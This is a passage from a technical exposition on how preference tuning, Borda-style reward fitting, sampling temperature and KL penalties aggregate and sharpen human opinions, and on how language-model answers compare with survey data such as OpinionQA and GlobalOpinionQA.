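| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | less than 0.001 |

B's reward is 0.31 higher than A's, and at a tilt strength of β = 4 that gap multiplies B's odds against A by about 3.4. A small difference in Borda counts can therefore become a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. The starting model still matters, because tuning multiplies its probabilities. For β below about 0.4, A remains more likely than B despite its lower reward.

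### The geometric pool that tuning almost produces

The exponential tilt would give preference tuning a neat interpretation if the reward were an average of what individual people want. Suppose person i has a reward function rᵢ. Tuning the model for that person alone would produce

πᵢ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(β·rᵢ(y)).

Next, suppose developers tune one model on the weighted average reward, Σ wᵢ · rᵢ(y), with weights that add up to one. The exponential turns the sum into a product:

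π₀(y) · e^(β·Σ wᵢ·rᵢ(y)) = [π₀(y) · e^(β·r₁(y))]^w₁ · … · [π₀(y) · e^(β·rₙ(y))]^wₙ.

After rescaling, the right-hand side is the geometric pool of the models that tuning on each person's reward alone would produce. Suppose tuning for each camp alone would reproduce that camp's probabilities for A, B and C. Then tuning on the average reward, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, would give the camps' geometric pool, in which B has the highest probability.

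Standard preference tuning doesn't average the annotators' rewards, because comparisons don't reveal that average. Even if each annotator picks according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, the data contain the average of σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(z)), not the average of the reward gaps. The logistic function σ flattens at both ends, so a very strong preference looks almost the same as a fairly strong one.

For example, suppose a tenth of the annotators prefer y to z by 4 points, and the rest prefer z by 0.215 points. Each response then wins half the time, as it would if no annotator had a preference, but the average gap is 0.21 points in favour of y. If the small group's preference doubled to 8 points, the average gap would almost triple to 0.61, while y's win rate would rise only from 50% to 50.2%.

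More data cannot fix this. Procaccia and colleagues prove that any method of turning comparisons into rewards can misestimate the average reward of some pair of annotators by an arbitrarily large amount, even when given the exact win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can recover even the order of the average rewards in every case. Their proof assumes that annotators always pick the response they value more.

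The Borda order matches the order of average rewards if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each response. This reasonably describes tired annotators making random mistakes. It doesn't describe two camps, because their disagreement is concentrated on particular answers.

### What the missing intensities cost

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a chatbot that advises high school students in the United States on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms those who need the money. Under Borda count, a response's score depends only on how many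 other responses each person ranks below it, so a low-income student's preference for information about the grant gets no extra weight even if that student can't afford college without it.

Gölz and colleagues measure how bad this can get by a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average value to users divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. Their theorems assume that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and prefers y to z with probability σ(η · (value of y − value of z)). A large η means people nearly always pick what they value more. When η is 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

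Now imagine that 20% of users value response X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value X at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With η at 5, X wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other response. Nothing in the win rates singles out X, yet its average value is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08. From examples of this kind, Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

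(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

provided there are many possible responses. For η = 5 this is about 2.5. Borda's worst case is higher than this bound but no higher than its square, about 6.4.

These limits apply when tuning can move the model anywhere. The penalty for straying from the starting model can make the outcome much worse. Suppose 97% of users value response Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 3% value Y at 1 and the rest at 0. Z appears in the comparisons 150 times as often as X or Y, but the starting model hardly ever produces it. With η still at 5, X beats Z in 3.2% of comparisons, and Y beats Z in 3.6% because the 3% strongly prefer Y. X beats Y in 71% of their direct comparisons, but these are so rare that Y still gets the higher reward. The penalty keeps Z rare, so tuning moves probability from X to Y. The average value is then 0.03, whereas favoring X would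 have given 0.19.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with η, and without limit if developers choose the two responses in a pair in a correlated way. Their construction depends on a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the starting model produces. It is not known whether the loss can be as bad when developers draw the pairs from the starting model. Nash learning from human feedback, a method that optimises directly against pairwise preferences, avoids the exponential loss.

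Comparisons can also lose information about intensity when nobody disagrees. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) consider a model that cannot tell several questions apart and must use the same strategy for all of them. Suppose one strategy is worth 1, 1 and 0 on three questions, a second is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and a third is worth 0, 0 and 1. The second has the highest total, 2.6, but the Borda count picks the first because it ranks first on two questions. Zhao and colleagues prove that every method based only on comparisons can fail this way, even with unlimited, error-free data. The worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

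Annotators may also apply different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. A reward model trained on the helpfulness judgments scored the harmful response above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness judgments and 25.1% for a model trained on both. The experiment shows that a single score blends the two criteria, but not that Borda is the rule for blending them.

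It is unclear whether a reward model should give full weight to the intensity of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Adding up values also assumes that a value of 1 represents the same strength of preference for everyone, which comparisons cannot establish.

### Near-duplicate responses

A response's Borda count depends on which alternatives it is compared with, so adding copies of a response can change the winner. If annotators compare several versions of B that differ only in wording, their preferences will split evenly. These even splits reduce the share of each version's comparisons that are easy wins over C.

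| Versions of B | Borda count of A | Borda count of each version of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

With four versions of B, A wins, although no annotator has changed their mind. Adding versions of C helps B instead, because B always beats C. A second version of C raises B's count to 0.80 and leaves A's at 0.60.

This problem arises easily in language-model training because a model usually generates the responses that annotators compare. Halpern and colleagues note that these responses tend to cluster around a few answers, each phrased in many ways. The size of a cluster reflects the model that wrote the responses more than what people prefer.

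Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is sensitive to near-duplicates even when it has the exact win rate for every pair. They also demonstrate this on a single prompt, "Describe Paris", using a language model to write the descriptions and simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Rewards trained on the original descriptions were highest for romance, while those trained after the team added near-copies of some descriptions were highest for art. The team built this example to show the effect and says it isn't evidence of how often duplicates distort real training.

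### When the reward model overrules everyone

If every annotator prefers one response to another, a reward model that can score each response independently will give the preferred one a higher score. Anyone who ranks the less preferred response above a third response also ranks the preferred one above it, so the preferred one has the higher Borda count. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so it cannot set each score independently and can fail to score the preferred response higher.

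*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score each response by a weighted sum of a fixed list of numerical features. It assumes that every annotator ranks all the responses and that each ranking also comes from some weighted sum of those features. Even then, fitting the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can rank a response above one that every annotator prefers to it. Majority labels don't prevent this, because every linear rule that uses only majority preferences makes the same error for some set of rankings.

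*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a one-judge case. In the version below, the judge weights the first feature by 0.1 and the second by 1. The fitted weights can take any values whose squares add up to one.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Judge's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
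| Second | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge prefers the second response to the third, but the fitted scores rank the third higher. The first response differs from the other two a hundred times as much as they differ from each other, so the loss falls fastest when nearly all the weight goes on feature 1. This weighting widens the score gaps between the first response and the other two, but it puts the second and third in the wrong order.

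Disagreement between judges can have the same effect as the limit on the weights. When judges split over a pair, a large gap between its rewards produces a high loss on the judgments that prefer the lower-reward item, and this keeps the weights small. The fit then prioritises the comparisons that affect the loss most, which may not be the unanimous ones.

A more flexible reward model does not fully solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. In each case they prove that a bad set of comparisons exists, but not that such sets are common. They restore unanimity for linear reward models when the comparisons point equally in all directions, have equal lengths, and meet some further assumptions.

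Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace the voters. A response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could then receive the higher reward.

### Majority cycles

Rewards are numbers, so they always put responses in a consistent order, but majority preferences may not have one. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair is tied, some set of rewards agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. The two camps' majorities contain no cycle, and rewards that rank A above B above C agree with all of them. The standard method doesn't find such rewards because it matches average win rates instead of majorities.

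When majority preferences form a cycle, no method can pick an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. Suppose the annotators are split evenly among the three rankings that illustrated Arrow's theorem: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Every answer then has a Borda count of 0.5, so all three rewards are equal and tuning leaves the starting model's probabilities unchanged. The result would be the same if the annotators had no preferences, even though two-thirds of them prefer the same answer in every pair.

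Liu and colleagues simulated random divisions of annotators among the six possible rankings of three responses and found a cycle in about 6% of them. If at least three annotators each choose a ranking at random, the probability that there is no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. The same holds if some responses tend to rank higher than others, as long as the responses' underlying weights stay within fixed limits.

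A chatbot has practically endless possible responses, so cycles somewhere among them are hard to avoid. But these theorems count any cycle, even one among three poor responses, which would do little harm if annotators agreed that a fourth was better than all of them. The theorems also assume that annotators draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, with no response standing out by more than a fixed factor. Real annotators often agree that some responses are far worse than others, which makes cycles less likely than under these assumptions, though Liu and colleagues note that cyclic majorities do occur in real data.

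## How one answer is chosen from a spread of answers

Decoding is the step that picks words from a model's probabilities, and it can change the pooling rule. Suppose training leaves a model with the linear pool of the two camps, which gives 0.44 to A, 0.39 to B and 0.17 to C. The decoding method then determines whether users see all three answers or only A.

Plain sampling preserves the spread of answers over many replies. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so each training text works like a vote for the answer it contains, and the answer with the most votes wins. Voting theorists call this the plurality rule. Answer A wins with 44% of the votes, although most texts give other answers.

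Greedy decoding can turn a small change in the sources into a completely different output. If camp 1's share of the texts rose from 54% to 56%, sampling would give A in 41% of replies instead of 40%, but greedy decoding would switch from never giving A to always giving it.

### Temperature

Most systems also allow something in between, through a setting called the temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales:

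P_T(o) = c · P(o)^(1/T).

A temperature of 0.25 raises each answer's probability to the fourth power. For A, B and C this gives 0.0375, 0.0231 and 0.0008. Dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.61, 0.38 and 0.01.

| Temperature | Power | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 1 (plain sampling) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
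| 0.25 | 4 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.23 | less than 0.001 |
| Approaching 0 (greedy) | unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As the power increases, small minorities disappear long before close rivals do. The fourth power raises A's odds against B only from 1.1 to 1.6, but it raises A's odds against C from 2.6 to 45.

Temperature acts on tokens rather than opinions, so wording matters too. Suppose half of the texts that support A begin with "Yes" and half with "Certainly", while each of the other two answers has a single opening word of its own. The four openings have probabilities of 0.22, 0.22, 0.39 and 0.17. Plain sampling still gives A 44% of the time, but greedy decoding now gives B, because A's probability is divided between two openings. At a temperature of 0.25, B gets 0.81 and A only 0.16.

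One way around this is to draw several complete replies and return the most common answer, even if the replies word it differently. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tried this with 16 replies per question on versions of Olmo 3, an open language model. On school mathematics problems, the base model got 56% right with greedy decoding, and voting added 24 points. Choosing the most likely token at each step evidently doesn't lead to the most likely final answer. Voting works well here because correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

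### Sharpened pools and the axioms

A sharpened linear pool is no longer a linear pool under any weights. Sharpening with the fourth power gives C a probability of 0.014, which is below both camp 1's 0.05 and camp 2's 0.35, and a weighted average can't be lower than all the numbers it averages.

It also violates event-wise independence. When camp 1 swaps its probabilities for B and C, as in the earlier test of this axiom, the linear pool for A stays at 0.44. But B and C now have 0.27 and 0.29, so neither is close to A, and the fourth power gives A 0.75 instead of 0.61. In the geometric pool, the same swap only raises A from 0.34 to 0.37.

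A low temperature also violates unanimity preservation. If both camps held camp 1's opinion, with 0.70 for A, the output would be 0.98. Multiplicative pooling of four such opinions would give the same result, but it suits only sources with independent evidence. A low temperature adds the extra confidence even without such evidence. A weaker kind of unanimity is still preserved, because if every source considers A the most likely answer, A remains the most likely output at every temperature.

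Sharpening also interferes with updating. The evidence was twice as likely if A was true as if B or C was. Updating the linear pool on it raises A to 0.61, and sharpening with the fourth power then raises A to 0.96. Sharpening first and updating afterwards gives 0.76. When updating comes first, the power applies to the evidence too, so a factor of 2 becomes a factor of 16. A sharpened geometric pool has the same problem, because its weights add up to four instead of one.

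Only plain sampling preserves the properties of the model's probabilities in the answers it produces. But users often want a single best answer, and sampling sometimes produces an answer to which the model assigned a low probability.

### How preference tuning magnifies small gaps

Users can often change the temperature, but they can't undo sharpening from training. Preference tuning multiplies the starting model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward, so even a slight majority among raters can become an overwhelming one.

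Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider raters who split 51 to 49 between two responses. A reward model that captures this split perfectly gives the first response a slightly higher score. If developers then maximise the reward with no penalty for diverging from the starting model, the tuned model always produces the first response.

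The penalty prevents this, but it brings in the starting model's preferences. Xiao and colleagues show that when β is 1, the tuned model's preference between two responses is the product of the starting model's preference and the raters' preference, rescaled. This is multiplicative pooling of two sources, the training text and the raters.

| Starting model's share for the first response | Raters' share | Tuned model's share |
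|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 20% | 70% | 37% |
| 99% | 30% | 98% |

The tuned model matches the raters only if the starting model gives the answers equal probability. If the starting model and the raters favor the same answer, the tuned model favors it more strongly than either. In the last row, the starting model is so one-sided that a clear majority of raters hardly changes the result. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority view almost disappears, preference collapse.

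They then compared pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models' preferences between two responses were very often close to 0% or 100%, while the reward models' were much closer to 50%. But these are preferences between exact wordings, and a model can prefer one text to another by 99 to 1 without preferring the opinion it expresses nearly as strongly. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one.

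The strength of the penalty matters at least as much. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the tuning objective itself produces the loss of variety, even when training works perfectly. Their explanation of the paper gives 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty, equivalent to a β of 1,000. At that β, a 51–49 split among raters, which is a reward gap of 0.04, multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty leaves every answer some probability and concludes that it prevents collapse. This is formally true, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁷ would never appear in practice.

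GX-Chen and colleagues also consider responses with equal rewards, which are common when a program marks answers right or wrong. The exponential factors then cancel, and the two responses keep the ratio they had in the starting model, however weak the penalty is, so a correct but unusual answer stays unusual. To fix this, they raise the reward of good responses that the starting model rarely gives. In tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, they report more variety with no loss of quality.

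Actual training can widen the ratio between A and B instead of preserving it. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse training on reward alone. They find that each answer's update is proportional to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. If A and B both earn 1 and C earns 0, A and B have the same advantage, 0.17. But A's update is 0.44 × 0.17 and B's is 0.39 × 0.17, so A's lead grows although nobody prefers it to B. The effect weakens as C's probability falls, because the advantages of A and B shrink towards zero.

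#### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

The standard penalty is the KL divergence from the tuned model to the starting model. On the usual account, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also gives, minimising a divergence in this direction favours a single peak, while the opposite direction favours covering all the peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this doesn't carry over to a penalty added to a reward, because changing the direction also changes the target distribution, which can have a single peak in either case.

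*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the reversed penalty, from the starting model to the tuned model, also lets the highest-scoring answer take nearly all the probability once its lead is large enough. Suppose an answer starts with a probability of 0.44 and leads all the others by the same reward gap. To reach 0.99, it needs a gap of about 4.8/β under the standard penalty and about 56/β under the reversed one. This is consistent with *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026), which recommends choosing the divergence carefully to preserve variety, because the choice can slow the concentration a lot even though it doesn't rule it out.

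### Raters who prefer typical text

The raters themselves may add to the sharpening. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour text that sounds familiar, apart from how good it is. They write the reward as true quality plus α times the logarithm of the starting model's probability, where α measures the strength of this typicality bias. Putting this reward into the exponential tilt gives

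π\*(y) = c · π₀(y)^(1 + αβ) · e^(β · true quality of y).

If several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their probabilities are proportional to the starting model's probabilities raised to a power greater than one. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

To estimate α, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and for helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

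This is good evidence that raters choose typical text more often, but weaker evidence of a bias, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or tone, and clear writing may be more predictable. The size of the effect is uncertain too. The estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the whole response. With a β of 10, the exponent is then about 1.06, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 is used directly. Typicality bias probably sharpens answers, but the estimate doesn't show that it is a main cause.

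Less common answers remain in the model to some extent after tuning. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the score for variety in writing by Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 22.5% before tuning to 5.3% after preference tuning. The tuned model scored about 15% when asked for several responses with a probability for each. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers worked about as well.

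### Which training stage narrows the answers

A model can favor one answer without having gone through RLHF, though early discussions mostly blamed RLHF for this. In 2022, users noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 tended to answer 97 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100, and many assumed reinforcement learning was responsible. OpenAI later revealed that it had made this model by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, in this case highly rated ones. The next version, text-davinci-003, did go through RLHF and didn't settle on 97 for the same prompt. These comparisons covered only a few prompts, and some people who wrote poetry with both models found the RLHF version more repetitive.

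Supervised fine-tuning can narrow the range of answers without any sharpening. It uses the same loss as text prediction, so its ideal result is a linear pool of the example responses. If a few people or models wrote all the examples, the pooling rule is still linear, but it applies to the opinions in their responses instead of those in the pretraining text.

Karouzos and colleagues list later papers that attribute the loss to supervised tuning in reasoning, to preference optimisation in storytelling and to the reward step in other creative work. To compare these training stages directly, they tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They drew 16 replies to each prompt and measured how far apart the replies were in meaning, using a model that turns sentences into vectors.

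The Think versions first learned from worked solutions by two other models, while the Instruct versions learned from a broader set of examples. Both then went through direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, mostly with automatically checked answers. The RL-Zero versions skipped the first two stages.

| Version | Supervised tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
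|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety. Supervised tuning caused the largest loss in both full versions, but preference optimisation also removed a lot when variety remained. Reinforcement learning had little effect on average, though on school mathematics it removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct version.

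The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the method. Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think model, which had already been through its own supervised stage, so the 38-point loss is the net result of a larger loss and a partial recovery. GPT models also judged some of the preference pairs, so the figures don't isolate the effect of human raters. Rewarding correct answers also doesn't always narrow the spread. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) simulated a small case with two equally good groups of answers. Standard reinforcement learning with a penalty kept both groups, but training a model to agree with a copy of itself that had seen one correct answer kept only the group that was slightly more common at the start.

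Some of the lost variety in Olmo 3 consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct replies, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. No such check exists for contested questions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes value-laden topics, the Think version lost 78% of the base model's variety. Its replies still contradicted one another fairly often, but the team couldn't tell whether the model was expressing different positions or just being inconsistent.

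## How closely model answers match public opinion

Opinion polls let researchers compare a model's answers with opinions that people have actually reported. The percentages in a poll are themselves a linear pool. Each respondent picks one option, which amounts to giving it a probability of 1 and the others 0, and the pollster averages these opinions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, define the human side of their comparison in this way:

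share of option o = Σₕ wₕ · (1 if person h chose o, otherwise 0).

The weights wₕ add up to one. They are equal unless the pollster adjusts them to correct for groups that the sample under-represents.

Geometric and multiplicative pooling don't work when each respondent picks a single option, because two respondents who pick different options together rule out every option. If a model's answer probabilities matched the polls on many questions, that would therefore be good evidence that it pools linearly and gives each person about the same weight.

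A mismatch is harder to interpret because either the weights given to each group or the pooling rule could cause it. Suppose a left-wing and a right-wing group of equal size answer two yes/no questions, one about a tax and one about a ban.

| Share saying yes | Tax | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing group | 80% | 60% |
| Right-wing group | 40% | 10% |
| Whole population | 60% | 35% |
| Linear pool with 90% of the weight on the left-wing group | 76% | 55% |
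| Population shares sharpened with the third power | 77% | 14% |

Lopsided weights and sharpening give nearly the same result on the tax, but they move the answer in opposite directions on the ban. Sharpening always moves it towards the majority, while lopsided weights move it towards the favoured group. Distinguishing them requires questions on which the favoured group is in the minority.

Polls also record choices rather than degrees of belief. If the two camps that disagree about A, B and C made up 60% and 40% of a population, a poll would show 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. The linear pool of their probabilities is 0.44 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.17 for C. A model could therefore pool those probabilities linearly, with the right weights, and still give answers that don't match the poll.

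### Two ways to measure the match

Many survey questions have ordered answers, and "a fair amount" is a smaller mistake than "not at all" when most people said "a great deal". Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, counting both how much moves and how many steps it moves. For N answers, their alignment score is

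alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1),

averaged over questions, so a perfect match scores 1. Total variation distance ignores the order. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which equals the share of probability that is on the wrong options. A perfect match scores 0.

Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% between "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all".

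| Model's answer probabilities | Alignment (higher is better) | Total variation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on each answer | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| All on "a fair amount" | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| All on "a great deal" | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| All on "not at all" | 0.33 | 0.90 |

For the even spread, probability of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15 has to move across the three gaps between neighbouring answers, so the distance is 0.50 and the alignment score is 1 − 0.50/3, or 0.83. A model can therefore score above 0.8 here without knowing anything about people's views. If a model puts all its probability on one answer, it scores better on total variation by choosing the most popular answer, but better on alignment by choosing one near the middle.

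### The first survey comparisons

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center, with answers from the public as a whole and from 60 demographic groups. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the same questions and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer, leaving out the option to refuse.

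None of the models matched the American public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public than any model was, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. Tuning on human feedback made the match worse. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was tuned this way, matched the public less well than davinci, a base model. It typically assigned a probability above 0.99 to a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

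Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, although AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models. None of the models closely matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people or Mormons.

To separate a narrow spread of answers from a political lean, the team compared the models with exaggerated, or sharpened, versions of each ideological group's answers. The answers of text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. In terms of the tax and the ban, this model had both lopsided weights and sharpening. But it was closer to conservatives on religion, so a single set of group weights can't describe its answers on all topics.

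*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. The researchers tested one Anthropic model that had gone through RLHF and further training on written principles. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make the model's answers closest to those of people who speak that language.

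One question asked people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, but 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. No weighted average of these three countries can fall below 41.2%. If those were the only two options, sharpening the American figure to 1.35% would require raising both shares to a power of about 12 and rescaling them to sum to 100%.

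The researchers could change the weights by naming a country in the prompt, but the answers stayed too narrow. When they asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave a stereotyped answer, assigning 73.9% to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% to "morally acceptable". In the survey, about 31% of Russians said unacceptable and 42.1% said acceptable.

It is less clear that preference tuning decides whose opinions a model resembles. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on that resemblance. They didn't report a comparison with the base model, so their result doesn't rule out a change early in tuning like the one in OpenAI's models.

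A developer's home country doesn't seem to determine how much weight a model gives each group's views either. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey answers from all three countries. None of the models matched its home country best, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese respondents worst of all. But Qwen3-4B has about a third as many parameters as the other two, so its small size may partly explain this.

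### Asking a model for percentages

Researchers can also ask a model to state what share of a group would choose each answer. This stated distribution usually matches polls much better than the model's answer probabilities do. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared these two methods with a third, in which the model writes a sequence of 30 answers as if it were drawing people from the group. It tested five models on questions from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books.

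| Method | Total variation distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Stated distribution | 0.226–0.291 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278–0.328 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.363 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.455–0.550 |

The answer probabilities matched public opinion less closely than an even spread across the answers did. Some of the sequences' error is unavoidable, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

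Sharpening accounts for much of the error in at least one model. When Meister and colleagues flattened GPT-4's answer probabilities by changing the temperature, its distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273. The even spread has a distance of 0.363, so GPT-4's narrow probabilities still contained information about which answers were more popular. For Llama 3 70B, the distance fell only from 0.495 to 0.469. A higher temperature would have reduced it further, since raising the temperature eventually produces the even spread.

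In a simpler test, Meister and colleagues removed doubt about what the models knew by telling them the bias of a coin before asking them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to heads and tails were far from that bias, even though the models could state it and their sequences of 30 flips roughly followed it. So ignorance of public opinion alone can't explain the poor match with polls.

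*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the advantage of stated distributions on a larger scale, with 32 million simulated answers from ten open models. The researchers described one survey respondent at a time to each model and then averaged the results over each subgroup, so they did the linear pooling themselves. Asking for percentages instead of reading the first token's probabilities reduced the total variation distance by about 0.22 and 0.30 for two German elections. For the 2016 American election, the reduction was only 0.03 and wasn't statistically significant.

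A model's ability to state the distribution of public opinion accurately is weak evidence that it has pooled anything. Its training text includes polls, so it can repeat percentages that a pollster calculated. Similarly, a person who has read the news can report poll results without being undecided about how to vote.

### What models state and what they answer

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) examine how closely the percentages a model states match its own answers. Their main comparison covers three open models and 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. They asked each model to answer as a typical respondent from each country, and then to state how that country's people would answer.

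| Model | Alignment of stated distribution | Alignment of answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.875 | 0.765 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.865 | 0.804 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.843 | 0.779 |

The stated distributions scored better than the answer probabilities for all three models because their spread across the answers was closer to the public's. They were no better at identifying the most popular answer. When the team scored only how close each distribution's top answer was to the public's, the stated distributions got 0.765 to 0.809 and the answer probabilities 0.748 to 0.813.

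Liu and colleagues measured the spread using entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one answer and 1 means it is spread evenly across the answers. People's answers averaged 0.766. The stated distributions were slightly flatter, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the answer probabilities were far more concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. On a question with four options, an entropy of 0.77 corresponds to about 63% on one answer and 12% on each of the others, while 0.17 corresponds to about 95.5% and 1.5%. Raising each probability to a power of about 2.5 and rescaling to sum to 1 would turn the first spread into the second.

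Sharpening can't explain everything, though. If a model's answer probabilities were a sharpened copy of its stated distribution, the two would always have the same top answer. They shared it on only 56.2% to 68.1% of questions without a country in the prompt, and 60.5% to 64.9% with one. Some of these mismatches may come from small errors, which could change the top answer in a stated distribution such as 30%, 28%, 22% and 20%. The rest must come from a difference in the weights, the rule or the way a model responds to the two prompts.

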